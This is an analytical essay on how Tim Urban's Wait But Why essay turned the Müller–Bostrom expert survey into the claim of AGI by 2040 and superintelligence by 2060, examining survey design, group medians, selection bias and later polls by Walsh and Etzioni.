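# How Wait But Why turned the Müller–Bostrom survey into "AGI by 2040, superintelligence by 2060"

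## What the Müller–Bostrom survey asked and what it found

Many people outside the field first encountered the prediction of human-level artificial intelligence around 2040 and superintelligence around 2060 in *The AI Revolution*, an essay by Tim Urban, the American writer and illustrator who co-founded the long-form blog Wait But Why. The blog published the essay in two parts, on 22 and 27 January 2015, and both dates appear in the second. Urban expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as intellectually capable as a human across the board, around 2040. He expected superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far smarter than any human across the board, around 2060. He took the first date from a survey and calculated the second himself by adding a guessed 20 years.

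Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, ran the survey in 2012 and 2013. Some people feared that very capable AI would arrive within decades and bring serious risks, while others considered the idea science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out how expert opinion was spread. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes an online form with four questions about the future of AI, three about the respondent and a box for comments. They kept it short to get more people to answer.

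### The questions

Müller and Bostrom first had to choose a term for what they were asking about. They thought "human-level intelligence" was an elusive notion that provokes resistance, and they worried that existing terms, such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence", would tie the questionnaire to a particular camp. So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it by behaviour, as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as ...". They thought such a system would very likely also pass a classic Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

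The wording was only partly neutral. The form still had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, and Müller and Bostrom's letter to the most-cited authors gave the full title of the book they wanted the results for, Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The new term did not last either. Urban spells out HLMI as "Human-Level Machine Intelligence" in a footnote on Wait But Why, and AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary that takes its wording from Bostrom's book, uses the same phrase.

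The definition is also loose enough that two people could agree about the technology and still give very different years. Müller and Bostrom conceded afterwards that it might have been better to specify "most", which could refer to most professions on a list or to the professions that most working people have. (One expert objected that they could not say what a "typical human" is, though they did answer in the end.) Respondents pointed out more gaps in remarks collected on PT-AI's web page *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One anonymous respondent noted that the target is easier to reach if "scientist" is one profession and harder if it is hundreds, and wondered whether a separate system built for each profession would count. If so, the respondent was not sure that the target still lay in the future. Another thought HLMI might be much easier to make than an AGI, because a bundle of narrow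 techniques could perhaps do most jobs without any general intelligence. Mark Bishop instead read the definition as requiring one machine that masters most professions simultaneously, and said this forced him to answer "never".

A later survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), also used the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, requiring machines to do all tasks better and more cheaply than humans. HLMI dates from the two surveys are therefore not directly comparable.

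Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom had respondents pick from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make them think about what HLMI would require. Cognitive science ranked first with 47.9%, and artificial neural networks ranked fourth with 39.6%. The choice of approach had no relevant correlation with the dates people gave.

The year 2040 comes from the next question. Respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and say "by what year" they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% "probability for such HLMI to exist". For each probability, they chose a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

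Suppose a respondent enters 2025, 2045 and 2090. They see a 10% chance that HLMI will exist by 2025, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090, which leaves a 10% chance that it won't exist by then. The 50% year means the respondent thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2045 as to arrive later or never, though it is easy to mistake for a prediction that HLMI will arrive in 2045.

The third question was about superintelligence. Respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist", then estimate the probability that, within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". (The wording on the form was "any human".) They did not have to name a year, so the survey contains no expert date for superintelligence, only estimates of the chance that it follows HLMI within those periods.

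The last question, again on the assumption that HLMI will exist, was "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

Tom Ziemke, a respondent whose remarks PT-AI collected, found it odd that two questions required people who doubt HLMI is possible to assume that it exists, and he expected the answers to be hard to interpret. His worry seems right to me for the sceptics' answers, but less so for everyone else's.

 

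Müller and Bostrom also tried to keep their questions comparable with earlier polls, most of which were small. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 respondents gave a 50% chance of machines passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. At another conference in 2011, 35 people gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. A 2006 vote at Dartmouth College had a very different result, but it was about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, a much harder target than doing most professions. Of the 123 participants, 41% thought machines would need more than 50 years to do this, and another 41% said they never would.

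### The four groups

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people, in four groups that they approached at different times.

The PT-AI group came from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Its 88 participants received invitations to the survey in November 2012. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress in AI would be easy. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for *What Computers Can't Do*, had been a keynote speaker. The 88 also included about 15 people from a workshop on philosophy and the web, several of whom did not respond. In all, 43 people responded (49%).

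The AGI-conference group was the 111 participants in two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence and one on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first and organised the second. They announced the poll at the meeting and sent it about ten days later. The vast majority of these participants did technical work, and they were committed to the view that AI research should return to pursuing general intelligence. This group had the highest response rate, 72 out of 111 (65%).

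For the EETN group, Müller and Bostrom surveyed members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence in April 2013. The association admits only published researchers. Of its around 250 members, 26 (10%) answered.

Müller and Bostrom built the TOP100 group from a list of the most-cited authors in AI, which they took from the search engine Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. They removed people who had died, added names to bring the list back to 100 and looked up email addresses on the web. The group consisted mostly of technical researchers, older and more senior than the average academic, and many were from the United States. Of the 100, 29 responded.

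Everyone except the Greek researchers received a personal link, which made uninvited answers very unlikely, followed by up to two reminders at ten-day intervals. The Greek association did not give out individual addresses, so its members got the invitation and reminders through a mailing list.

In total, the survey received 170 responses from 549 invitations, or 31%. Somewhat fewer than 170 people responded, because Müller and Bostrom sent one invitation to anyone who belonged to two groups but counted the reply in both. Computer scientists gave 107 of the responses and philosophers gave 20. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their own expertise at an average of 5.85 on the survey's questions and 6.26 in technical AI work.

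### The answers

Most of the published results are medians, meaning the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from earliest to latest. If five people give 50% years of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, the median is 2040. If the last person says 2070 instead, the median stays at 2040, but the mean, or ordinary average, falls from 2133 to 2047.

| Group | Responses | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
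|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI-conference | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All responses | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The bottom row holds the pooled medians, which treat all the responses as one set, and Urban's 2040 is the 50% year in that row. It coincides with the median of the AGI-conference group, which supplied 42% of the responses. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. (Anyone who checks these figures against AI Impacts will find 2040 for the TOP100 group as well. That summary gives the group the same three years as the pooled row, which looks like a copying slip.)

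The groups hardly differ on the 10% year. Their median 90% years range from 2065 to 2080, except for the Greek researchers' median of 2093. Opinion varied greatly within each group, and the pooled 50% years have a standard deviation of 153 years.

That spread also explains why the mean 50% year is 2081, four decades after the median. Respondents could choose years from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only pull the mean later. With about 160 answers, changing one from 2040 to 5000 adds roughly 18 years to the mean and barely changes the median. The median better represents the typical respondent's view, but it doesn't show how many people expected a much longer wait.

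It also leaves out those who expected no HLMI at all. Seven respondents (4.1%) answered "never" at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) did at the 90% mark, and Müller and Bostrom excluded these answers from the averages. They appear to have excluded them from the medians too. If so, the exclusion matters little for 2040, because counting "never" as later than any year would shift the median by only three or four respondents. At the 90% mark it would shift by about 14, so 2075 would probably have come out later.

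Answers to the first question suggest that there were more doubters than the "never" box recorded. About 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 7 answered "never" at the 50% mark, so at least 23 of the 30 must have given a year or left the field blank. Ziemke complained that the list had no option for people who merely doubted that the aim would ever be achieved, so some people with that view may have ticked the closest option.

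The pooled median estimates for superintelligence were a 10% chance within 2 years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30 years. The mean estimates were 19% and 62%. The groups disagreed far more about the 30-year figure than about the date of HLMI. The median for that figure was 90% in the AGI-conference group and 50% in the TOP100 group. Müller and Bostrom nevertheless write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, and they give no probability.

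On the impact question, respondents gave a mean probability of 52% to a good or extremely good outcome, 17% to a neutral one, and 31% to a bad or extremely bad one, including 18% for existential catastrophe. The two conference groups were more pessimistic than the two groups of mostly technical researchers. The TOP100 group gave the bad outcomes a combined 21%, compared with 36% in the AGI-conference group.

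Müller and Bostrom remark near the start of the chapter that predictions about AI are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. (From 2013, the year 2040 was 27 years away.) They also worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would be less inclined to reply, and they pressed a few of the non-respondents for answers. Their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions, and they advised treating the results with some caution.

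Müller and Bostrom put their main finding into words as a range, not as the single year 2040. They wrote "around 2040-2050" in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), the short version of the chapter, and "2040-50" in the chapter's conclusion. The range matches the spread of the four group medians. The sentence in the conclusion also replaces HLMI with "overall human ability", which is close to the notion they had coined the term HLMI to avoid.

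## How the essay got from the survey to 2040 and 2060

In the second part of the Wait But Why essay, Urban treats superintelligence as a "tripwire" that will send humanity either to extinction or to a kind of immortality, so he most wanted to know when it would arrive. Müller and Bostrom had not asked that question in their survey. Urban sorts the thinkers he had read into camps. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and others expect superintelligence within a few decades. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the psychologist Gary Marcus think Kurzweil's camp badly underestimates the problem. Bostrom thinks neither side has grounds for certainty about the timing, and Dreyfus doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive. Urban then asks what these opinions amount to when combined, and answers with the survey.

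### New names for old terms

Urban quotes the survey's date question correctly, including the term "HLMI", but changes the term when he paraphrases. His footnote spells out the abbreviation and adds "or what we're calling AGI". From then on he writes about AGI, which has to match humans "across the board".

HLMI and AGI are different targets, and it isn't obvious which is harder. HLMI only has to manage most professions, so a machine could qualify while failing at a fifth of them. AGI doesn't allow that, which would put it later. But many professions are manual, and a system that equalled humans in every intellectual respect but had no usable body couldn't lay bricks or nurse patients. It might therefore count as AGI years before anyone built HLMI. Perhaps many respondents would have given the same years for both, but nobody asked them.

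The direction of the change is clearer for superintelligence. The survey form described a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. This is less demanding than the definition in Müller and Bostrom's introduction, where a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Urban's version is more demanding than either. He imagines a machine as far above humans as humans are above ants, then explains that the superintelligence he has in mind is far beyond even that. Someone could consistently give the machine on the form a 75% chance and Urban's a much lower one.

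Urban also gave the survey's 10%, 50% and 90% years everyday names. He called the 10% year an "optimistic year", the 50% year a "realistic guess" and the 90% year a "safe guess", though his list of results labels the last one "pessimistic". The 2040 date appears as "Median realistic year (50% likelihood): 2040". He keeps the percentages next to the labels and explains the 50% year correctly.

The labels still shift the meaning a little. "Realistic" invites readers to take the 50% year for a prediction, and "pessimistic" sounds like the worst case, though one chance in ten lies beyond it. ("Optimistic" also takes it for granted that sooner is better, which is odd in an essay that spends so long on extinction.)

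Urban writes that the survey "asked hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences". It did invite 549 people, but only 170 responses came back. Of those, 55 came from the Greek association and the list of most-cited authors, neither of which was tied to a conference. The other 115 came from people who had attended one, but they also answered online afterwards, more than a year later in the case of the PT-AI group. The first part of the essay attributes the 2040 median to "a survey of hundreds of scientists", though 20 of the responses came from philosophers. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes that passage at length.

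Urban is probably wrong to conclude from the 90% median of 2075 that "over half of the group of AI experts" is almost certain that AGI will arrive within a teenager's lifetime. Müller and Bostrom seem to have left out of that median the 28 respondents who ticked "never" at the 90% mark. If so, at most 142 responses named a year, and half of 142 is 71, or 42% of the full 170. The share would be somewhat higher if several people named 2075 exactly, but it would exceed half only if a good many did.

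### The second poll

Urban backs up the 2040 figure with another poll, which he takes from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Barrat and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel polled participants at Goertzel's annual AGI conference. Of the respondents, 42% expected AGI by 2030, another 25% by 2050, another 20% by 2100 and 10% after that, while 2% said never. Urban calls this "pretty similar" to Müller and Bostrom's results.

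The result is similar. The cumulative share passes 50% in the 2030–2049 bracket, and if the answers in that bracket were spread evenly, the median would be around 2036. How much this adds to the case for 2040 depends on who answered and what they were asked.

*AGI-11 survey* (Mills 2018) describes the poll in more detail. Barrat and Goertzel emailed participants two questions after the 2011 conference, which had more than 200 registrations, and 60 people replied. In the first question, respondents picked the period in which AGI, "however I define it", would arrive. The second was a true-or-false question about whether AGI would be a net positive for humankind, and about 85% chose true. In the comments, many respondents complained about the poll's structure and suggested more or different options.

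"However I define it" is a serious problem for a question about dates. One person may have had in mind a program that holds a decent conversation, and another a machine that can do original science. They could both tick "before 2030", or give dates a century apart while agreeing about the technology. The brackets also hide uncertainty, because someone who gives AGI a 45% chance before 2030 may tick the same box as someone who is sure of it. The 42% is therefore a share of people and doesn't measure how confident they were.

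The bigger weakness is that the sample isn't independent. The AGI Conference's *Announcement* for 2011 describes the conference series as the only major one "devoted wholly and specifically" to creating AI with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. The next conference in the series supplied most of the AGI-conference group, which weighed most heavily in Müller and Bostrom's pooled figures. Both polls therefore drew heavily on the same community, and some people may have answered both, so one poll is a weak check on the other.

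The small 2009 poll that Müller and Bostrom used for comparison also came from this conference series, and its median 50% year for passing a Turing test was also 2040. Its median 10% and 90% years were 2020 and 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Müller and Bostrom's pooled medians for HLMI are the same except for the 10% year, which differs by two years. The 2009 poll had a different target and a tiny sample, so the match is partly luck. Still, the people who went to these conferences seem to have held much the same view for several years, and Barrat's poll is more evidence of that view than of what AI researchers elsewhere believed.

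Urban also finds it "striking" that only 2% of Barrat's respondents thought AGI would never come. But they were attending a conference about building AGI, so they were unlikely to think it impossible. He doesn't mention the "never" answers in the larger survey, which were far more common at the 90% mark.

### Adding 20 years

After settling on 2040 for AGI, Urban estimates how long the transition to superintelligence would take. He reports the survey's median answers, a 10% chance within 2 years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30. Neither is a 50% figure, and Urban acknowledges that we "don't know from this data the length of this transition" that the median participant would have considered 50% likely. "For ballpark purposes", he estimates that they would have said 20 years, and he adds this to 2040 to get 2060.

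This is an honest way to produce a rough number, because readers can see which part came from the survey and which part is Urban's guess, and can redo the sum with a different one.

In the next sentence, Urban attributes the 2060 estimate to the experts. He writes that the median opinion, "the one right in the center of the world of AI experts", holds that the "most realistic guess" for the tripwire is 2060, though he still shows the sum in square brackets, with the words "our estimated prediction". He then cautions that all these statistics are speculative, but says that a large portion of the people who know most about the topic would agree that 2060 is "a very reasonable estimate". They might have agreed, but Müller and Bostrom never asked them about that year.

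Later in the essay, Urban drops the caveats. Comparing Kurzweil's forecasts with other people's, he refers to "the median respondent on Müller and Bostrom's survey (AGI by 2040, ASI by 2060)". Near the end he writes that "the median expert put that moment at 2060". A reader who had skipped the calculation, or forgotten it after several thousand words, would naturally assume that Müller and Bostrom had asked for a superintelligence date and that 2060 was the median answer.

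The comparison with Kurzweil depends on this. Kurzweil expected AGI by 2029 and superintelligence, along with a transformed world, by 2045. Urban finds him more ambitious than the median respondent "but not by that much", and the differences are only 11 and 15 years. Luke Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought Urban should have used the TOP100 group's 50% year, 2050. With that year and the same method for estimating the gap between AGI and superintelligence, the differences would be 21 and 35 years.

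The 20-year gap is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Urban thinks it "distinctly possible" that a vastly superior machine will follow very shortly after the first AGI, and he describes a late stage in which a system climbs several levels of intelligence every second. His story of a handwriting machine that kills everyone relies on a similar leap. If that happens, superintelligence will arrive in about the same year as AGI, not 20 years later. The survey's 10% figure for superintelligence within two years of AGI suggests that the typical respondent considered this unlikely.

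### Is 20 years a fair guess?

Neither Urban nor Müller and Bostrom made the calculations that follow, which use only the published medians.

The simplest way to estimate the missing figure is to draw a straight line from 10% at 2 years to 75% at 30 years. The line rises 65 percentage points in 28 years, or about 2.3 points a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 50% takes a little over 17 years, so the line reaches 50% about 19 years after HLMI. Urban's estimate of 20 years is nearly right if the chance grows evenly.

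The probability of superintelligence need not grow evenly. If it has a 5% chance of arriving in each year after HLMI, provided it hasn't arrived already, the total chance is 10% after 2 years and 79% after 30, close to both medians, and passes 50% in the fourteenth year. A lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times that are mostly short but sometimes very long, can match both points exactly. It rises quickly, then flattens out, and crosses 50% after about 12 years. The two medians don't determine which shape is best, so anything from 12 to 20 years is defensible, and Urban's guess is at the long end.

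The choice of group matters more than the choice of curve. This table applies both the straight line and the lognormal curve to each group's medians and adds the result to that group's 50% year for HLMI.

| Group | 50% year for HLMI | Gap, straight line | Sum | Gap, lognormal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-conference | 2040 | 15 years | 2055 | 7 years | 2047 |
| PT-AI | 2048 | 24 years | 2072 | 19 years | 2067 |
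| EETN | 2050 | 27 years | 2077 | 25 years | 2075 |
| TOP100 | 2050 | 30 years | 2080 | 30 years | 2080 |
| All responses | 2040 | 19 years | 2059 | 12 years | 2052 |

The TOP100 sum of 2080 is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on a curve to estimate the gap, because that group's median answer for the 30-year gap was exactly 50%. With the straight line, the AGI-conference group's date is earlier than Urban's, and the other three groups' dates are at least 12 years later than his. The order of the groups is the same whichever curve you use.

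### Medians don't add

Another problem is that the median date of HLMI plus the median gap generally isn't the median date of superintelligence, although the same sum works for averages. This would be true even if Müller and Bostrom had asked for the 50% gap directly.

A forecaster might think HLMI is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040 or 2080, and that superintelligence is equally likely to follow 2, 20 or 60 years later, whichever date is right. The median date is 2040 and the median gap is 20 years, so Urban's method gives 2060. But the nine equally likely combinations put superintelligence in 2032, 2042, 2050, 2060, 2082, 2090, 2100, 2100 and 2140, with a median of 2082. This forecaster sees only a four in nine chance that superintelligence will exist by 2060.

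This is because both lists extend much further above their middle value than below it. A late HLMI date or a long gap can delay superintelligence by 40 years, while an early date brings it forward by only 10 years and a short gap by only 18. If the lists were symmetrical, say 2030, 2040 and 2050 with gaps of 2, 20 and 38 years, the median of the sums would be 2060. It would also be 2060 with the original lists if the short gap always went with the early date and the long gap with the late one, so the example depends on the gap being independent of the date.

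The example exaggerates because its late dates are so late. A fairer test uses an imaginary respondent who gave all five pooled medians: 2022, 2040 and 2075 for HLMI, then 10% and 75% for the gap. If the chance of HLMI is spread evenly between those years, and the gap follows the straight line and is independent of the date, this respondent's chance of superintelligence by 2060 is between 41% and 48%. The exact figure depends on what happens more than 30 years after HLMI, which the form didn't cover. The chance reaches 50% between 2061 and 2069. If the gap instead follows a steady 5% a year, the chance reaches 50% around 2062, and with the lognormal curve, around 2063.

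So 2060 is easier to defend than the method Urban used to reach it. His gap between AGI and superintelligence was somewhat too long, which made the date later, while adding medians made it earlier. For this imaginary respondent, the two errors roughly cancel.

But it's possible that no respondent gave those five answers. The person with the median HLMI date may not be the person with the median gap, and the medians don't show which dates went with which gaps. Early dates and short gaps may have tended to go together, since the AGI-conference group had both the earliest 50% year for HLMI and the highest chance of a quick transition. If so, the median of the individual sums would be closer to the sum of the medians, and "the median expert" would fall between people who expected superintelligence in the 2050s or sooner and people who expected it around 2080 or later.

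Finally, respondents answered the gap question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so any date calculated from their answers depends on that assumption too. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040 but only a 60% chance of ever existing. If it does exist, they think there is a 75% chance that superintelligence follows within 30 years and no chance that it comes later. Their overall chance of superintelligence is 75% of 60%, or 45%. It never reaches 50%, but Urban's method would still give a year by which it does. The 28 respondents who ticked "never" at the 90% mark were also less than 90% sure that HLMI would ever exist, though not necessarily as doubtful as the person in this example.

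Urban writes that for "a huge part of the scientific community" the question is when superintelligence will arrive, not whether it will. The survey question about the gap between HLMI and superintelligence can't support that claim, because Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist.

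## Whether the respondents spoke for AI researchers

Urban presented the survey's median opinion as the central view among AI experts, but several AI researchers disagreed. The main criticism comes from Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he points out that only 29 of the 170 responses came from leading experts, meaning the TOP100 group. The largest group, with 72 responses, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. Much AI research at the time dealt with specialised tasks, such as playing Go or interpreting mammograms. People who work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early, since few would devote a career to something they thought was centuries away.

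The AGI-conference group had the highest response rate. It received 20% of the invitations and supplied 42% of the responses, while the Greek association received 46% of the invitations and supplied 15% of the responses.

### How much the date moves

A pooled median has to lie somewhere between the lowest and highest group medians, which here means between 2040 and 2050. It came out at the very bottom of that range, on the AGI-conference group's own 50% year. (Many people probably chose the round number 2040, which would have helped to hold the median there.)

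Leaving out the AGI-conference group moves the median estimate for HLMI from 2040 to between 2048 and 2050. The published figures show that in each of the other three groups, at least half of the answers were 2048 or later and at least half were 2050 or earlier, so the same must be true of the three groups combined.

Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar correction in his May 2015 reply to Urban. He objected that the combined figure drew on surveys of people who were "mostly not AI scientists", and he preferred the TOP100 group's 2050. He added in brackets, "Not a big difference, though." That seems fair given how widely the answers varied, although for Urban's readers in 2015 the later date was 35 years away instead of 25.

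Muehlhauser's description fits the PT-AI group, most of whom were theorists, better than the respondents as a whole. Computer scientists gave 107 of the 170 responses (63%), so Urban wasn't presenting laypeople's views as expert opinion. But this doesn't answer Walsh's criticism, because a computer scientist could also belong to the small minority of AI researchers who were trying to build general intelligence directly, and the AGI conferences attracted those people.

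The group's other answers were less unusual than its median 50% year. Its median 10% and 90% years were within five years of the TOP100 group's, and its mean 50% year was 2073, a year later than the TOP100 mean. A few very late answers could have raised the mean that much, so the two groups may still have differed in their typical views. But with answers that late, not everyone at the AGI conferences can have been an enthusiast.

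An early date is not necessarily biased, either. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion post for readers of Bostrom's book, compares AGI researchers with other AI researchers, using a MIRI-commissioned collection of public predictions. The AGI researchers' predictions looked like the most optimistic half of the predictions from AI researchers generally. According to the post, sampling such optimistic communities probably biases the median by no more than a few decades. The post also raises the possibilities that AGI researchers understand the problem better, and that mainstream researchers give dates that are too late because they remember the field's failed promises and want to stay respectable.

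### The people who didn't answer

Reweighting the groups can't correct for selection bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from the people they are taken to represent. Müller and Bostrom got no response to 379 of their 549 invitations. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was among those who refused, telling them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing such a questionnaire was a waste of time. If many others didn't respond for the same reason, the survey lost the people most likely to answer "never" or to name a very late year.

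Müller and Bostrom checked for bias in who responded by picking 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100 group, and pressing them by personal email to answer, which three did. They didn't check the AGI-conference group because, they wrote, it "appears already biased in the opposite direction". They couldn't check the Greek group because they had no record of which members had replied.

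The two extra respondents from the TOP100 group gave 50% years for HLMI that averaged about 2025 and 90% years that averaged about 2030, 25 and 40 years before their group's medians. The one from the PT-AI group gave a 50% year several decades after that group's median. (The published differences from the group's mean and median imply 2083 and 2103 respectively, so one of those differences is probably a misprint.) Müller and Bostrom reported no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

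Three people can't tell us much about 379. These three are also the wrong ones to ask, because they answered when pressed, while anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus would be among the 25 who still didn't. In the TOP100 group, 29 people responded and 71 didn't. Whatever the 29 said, the median for the full 100 would be more than a century away if 51 of those who didn't answer thought HLMI was that distant, and 2030 or earlier if 51 of them expected it by 2030.

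People may also have been more likely to reply if they knew who was asking. Müller and Bostrom assumed most people in the Greek and TOP100 groups had never heard of them, and both groups replied at much lower rates than the two conference groups, whose members knew of them.

### Walsh's survey

Walsh criticised the sample and also put the question to different people. He surveyed them between 20 January and 5 February 2017, mainly to test a well-known estimate that 47% of jobs in the United States were at risk of automation. Respondents classified 70 occupations as at risk or not, then gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Walsh kept Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, so his dates are easier to compare with theirs than dates from the surveys led by Katja Grace, which did not.

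Walsh surveyed 200 authors from two selective AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and 101 roboticists, who were either authors from a leading robotics conference or Fellows of a professional society. For comparison, he also collected 548 responses from readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics. These readers found the survey through an article about a program that had beaten top poker players.

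| Survey | Group | Responses | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh | AI authors | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh | Roboticists | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh | News site readers | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom | TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom | All responses | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Walsh notes that Müller and Bostrom's respondents came closest to his non-experts, which makes it harder to present 2040 as the expert view. But the match is close only for the 10% and 50% years. Müller and Bostrom's pooled 90% year is 15 years later than the non-experts', though still more than 30 years earlier than either expert group's.

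The gap of about four years between the two surveys doesn't explain why Walsh's experts gave later dates. AI had advanced quickly in that time, especially in deep learning, and Walsh thought this progress might make the predictions earlier.

The answer options are a bigger problem. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year up to 5000, while Walsh offered only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never". Nobody could answer 2061, so Walsh got that figure by interpolating between the shares of people who had chosen 2050 or earlier and 2075 or earlier. His data therefore place the AI authors' median between 2050 and 2075, and anyone who had 2055 in mind had to pick one or the other. His 90% years are even less certain. The medians for both expert groups fall under "after 2100", which has no upper limit to interpolate towards, and Walsh doesn't explain how he arrived at 2109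 and 2118.

Still, the readers worked through the same occupations and chose from the same options, and their median was 2039, so the form alone can't explain why the experts' median was in the 2060s. The gap of more than 20 years between experts and readers is the firmest result in Walsh's survey, though people who click through from an article about poker-playing AI aren't typical of the public.

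This undermines 2040 less if Walsh's AI authors are compared with the TOP100 group rather than the pooled sample. Their median was 21 years later than the pooled median but only 11 years later than the TOP100 median, so the make-up of the pooled sample accounts for about half of the difference. The coarse answer options, or chance in a group of 29, could account for much of the rest. Walsh also doesn't report how many AI authors he invited, so his sample may also be missing skeptics who, like Dreyfus, declined to answer.

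### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, complained in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* that Bostrom's book relied on a combination of four surveys without giving their response rates or wording, and without accounting for the data collected in Greece. Müller and Bostrom's chapter gives both the response rates and the wording. The objection to the Greek data is weak, because the Greek group (EETN) had a 50% year ten years later than the pooled one, so removing it could only leave the pooled date unchanged or make it earlier.

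Etzioni wanted the opinion of leading researchers, so in March 2016 he had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) poll its Fellows, an honour that AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes as usually reflecting at least ten years of significant contributions. The poll had a single question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 193 Fellows, 80 (41%) answered:

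| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5% of respondents put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". One Fellow commented that it would most likely take centuries, "but not never". Fellows who gave their names included Geoff Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

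The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and had chosen "more than 25 years", yet he was one of the best-known researchers warning about the risk. Etzioni hadn't asked whether superintelligence was a threat, they pointed out, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked about its impact, and more than half of the TOP100 respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. They also argued that the two sets of dates were consistent. If most of Bostrom's respondents needed more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI, most of Etzioni's would naturally put superintelligence more than 25 years away. His headline, they wrote, could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence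 inevitable. (That goes too far as well, since expecting something isn't the same as thinking it inevitable.)

In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he welcomed the agreement that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that claims about AI risk need data and that his article had supplied some, but he didn't address the argument that his data agreed with Bostrom's. He had never dismissed the long-term worry entirely. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, quotes him as saying that it is reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a timescale of 50 or 100 years and more.

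Dafoe and Russell were right about the dates. Twenty-five years from March 2016 is 2041, so someone who accepted Urban's date of 2060 for superintelligence would have ticked "more than 25 years". So would the imaginary respondent who gave all five of Müller and Bostrom's pooled medians, since on the same assumptions as before, that person sees only about a one in five chance of superintelligence by 2041. The poll doesn't contradict the 2040 date for AGI, because Etzioni didn't ask about human-level AI.

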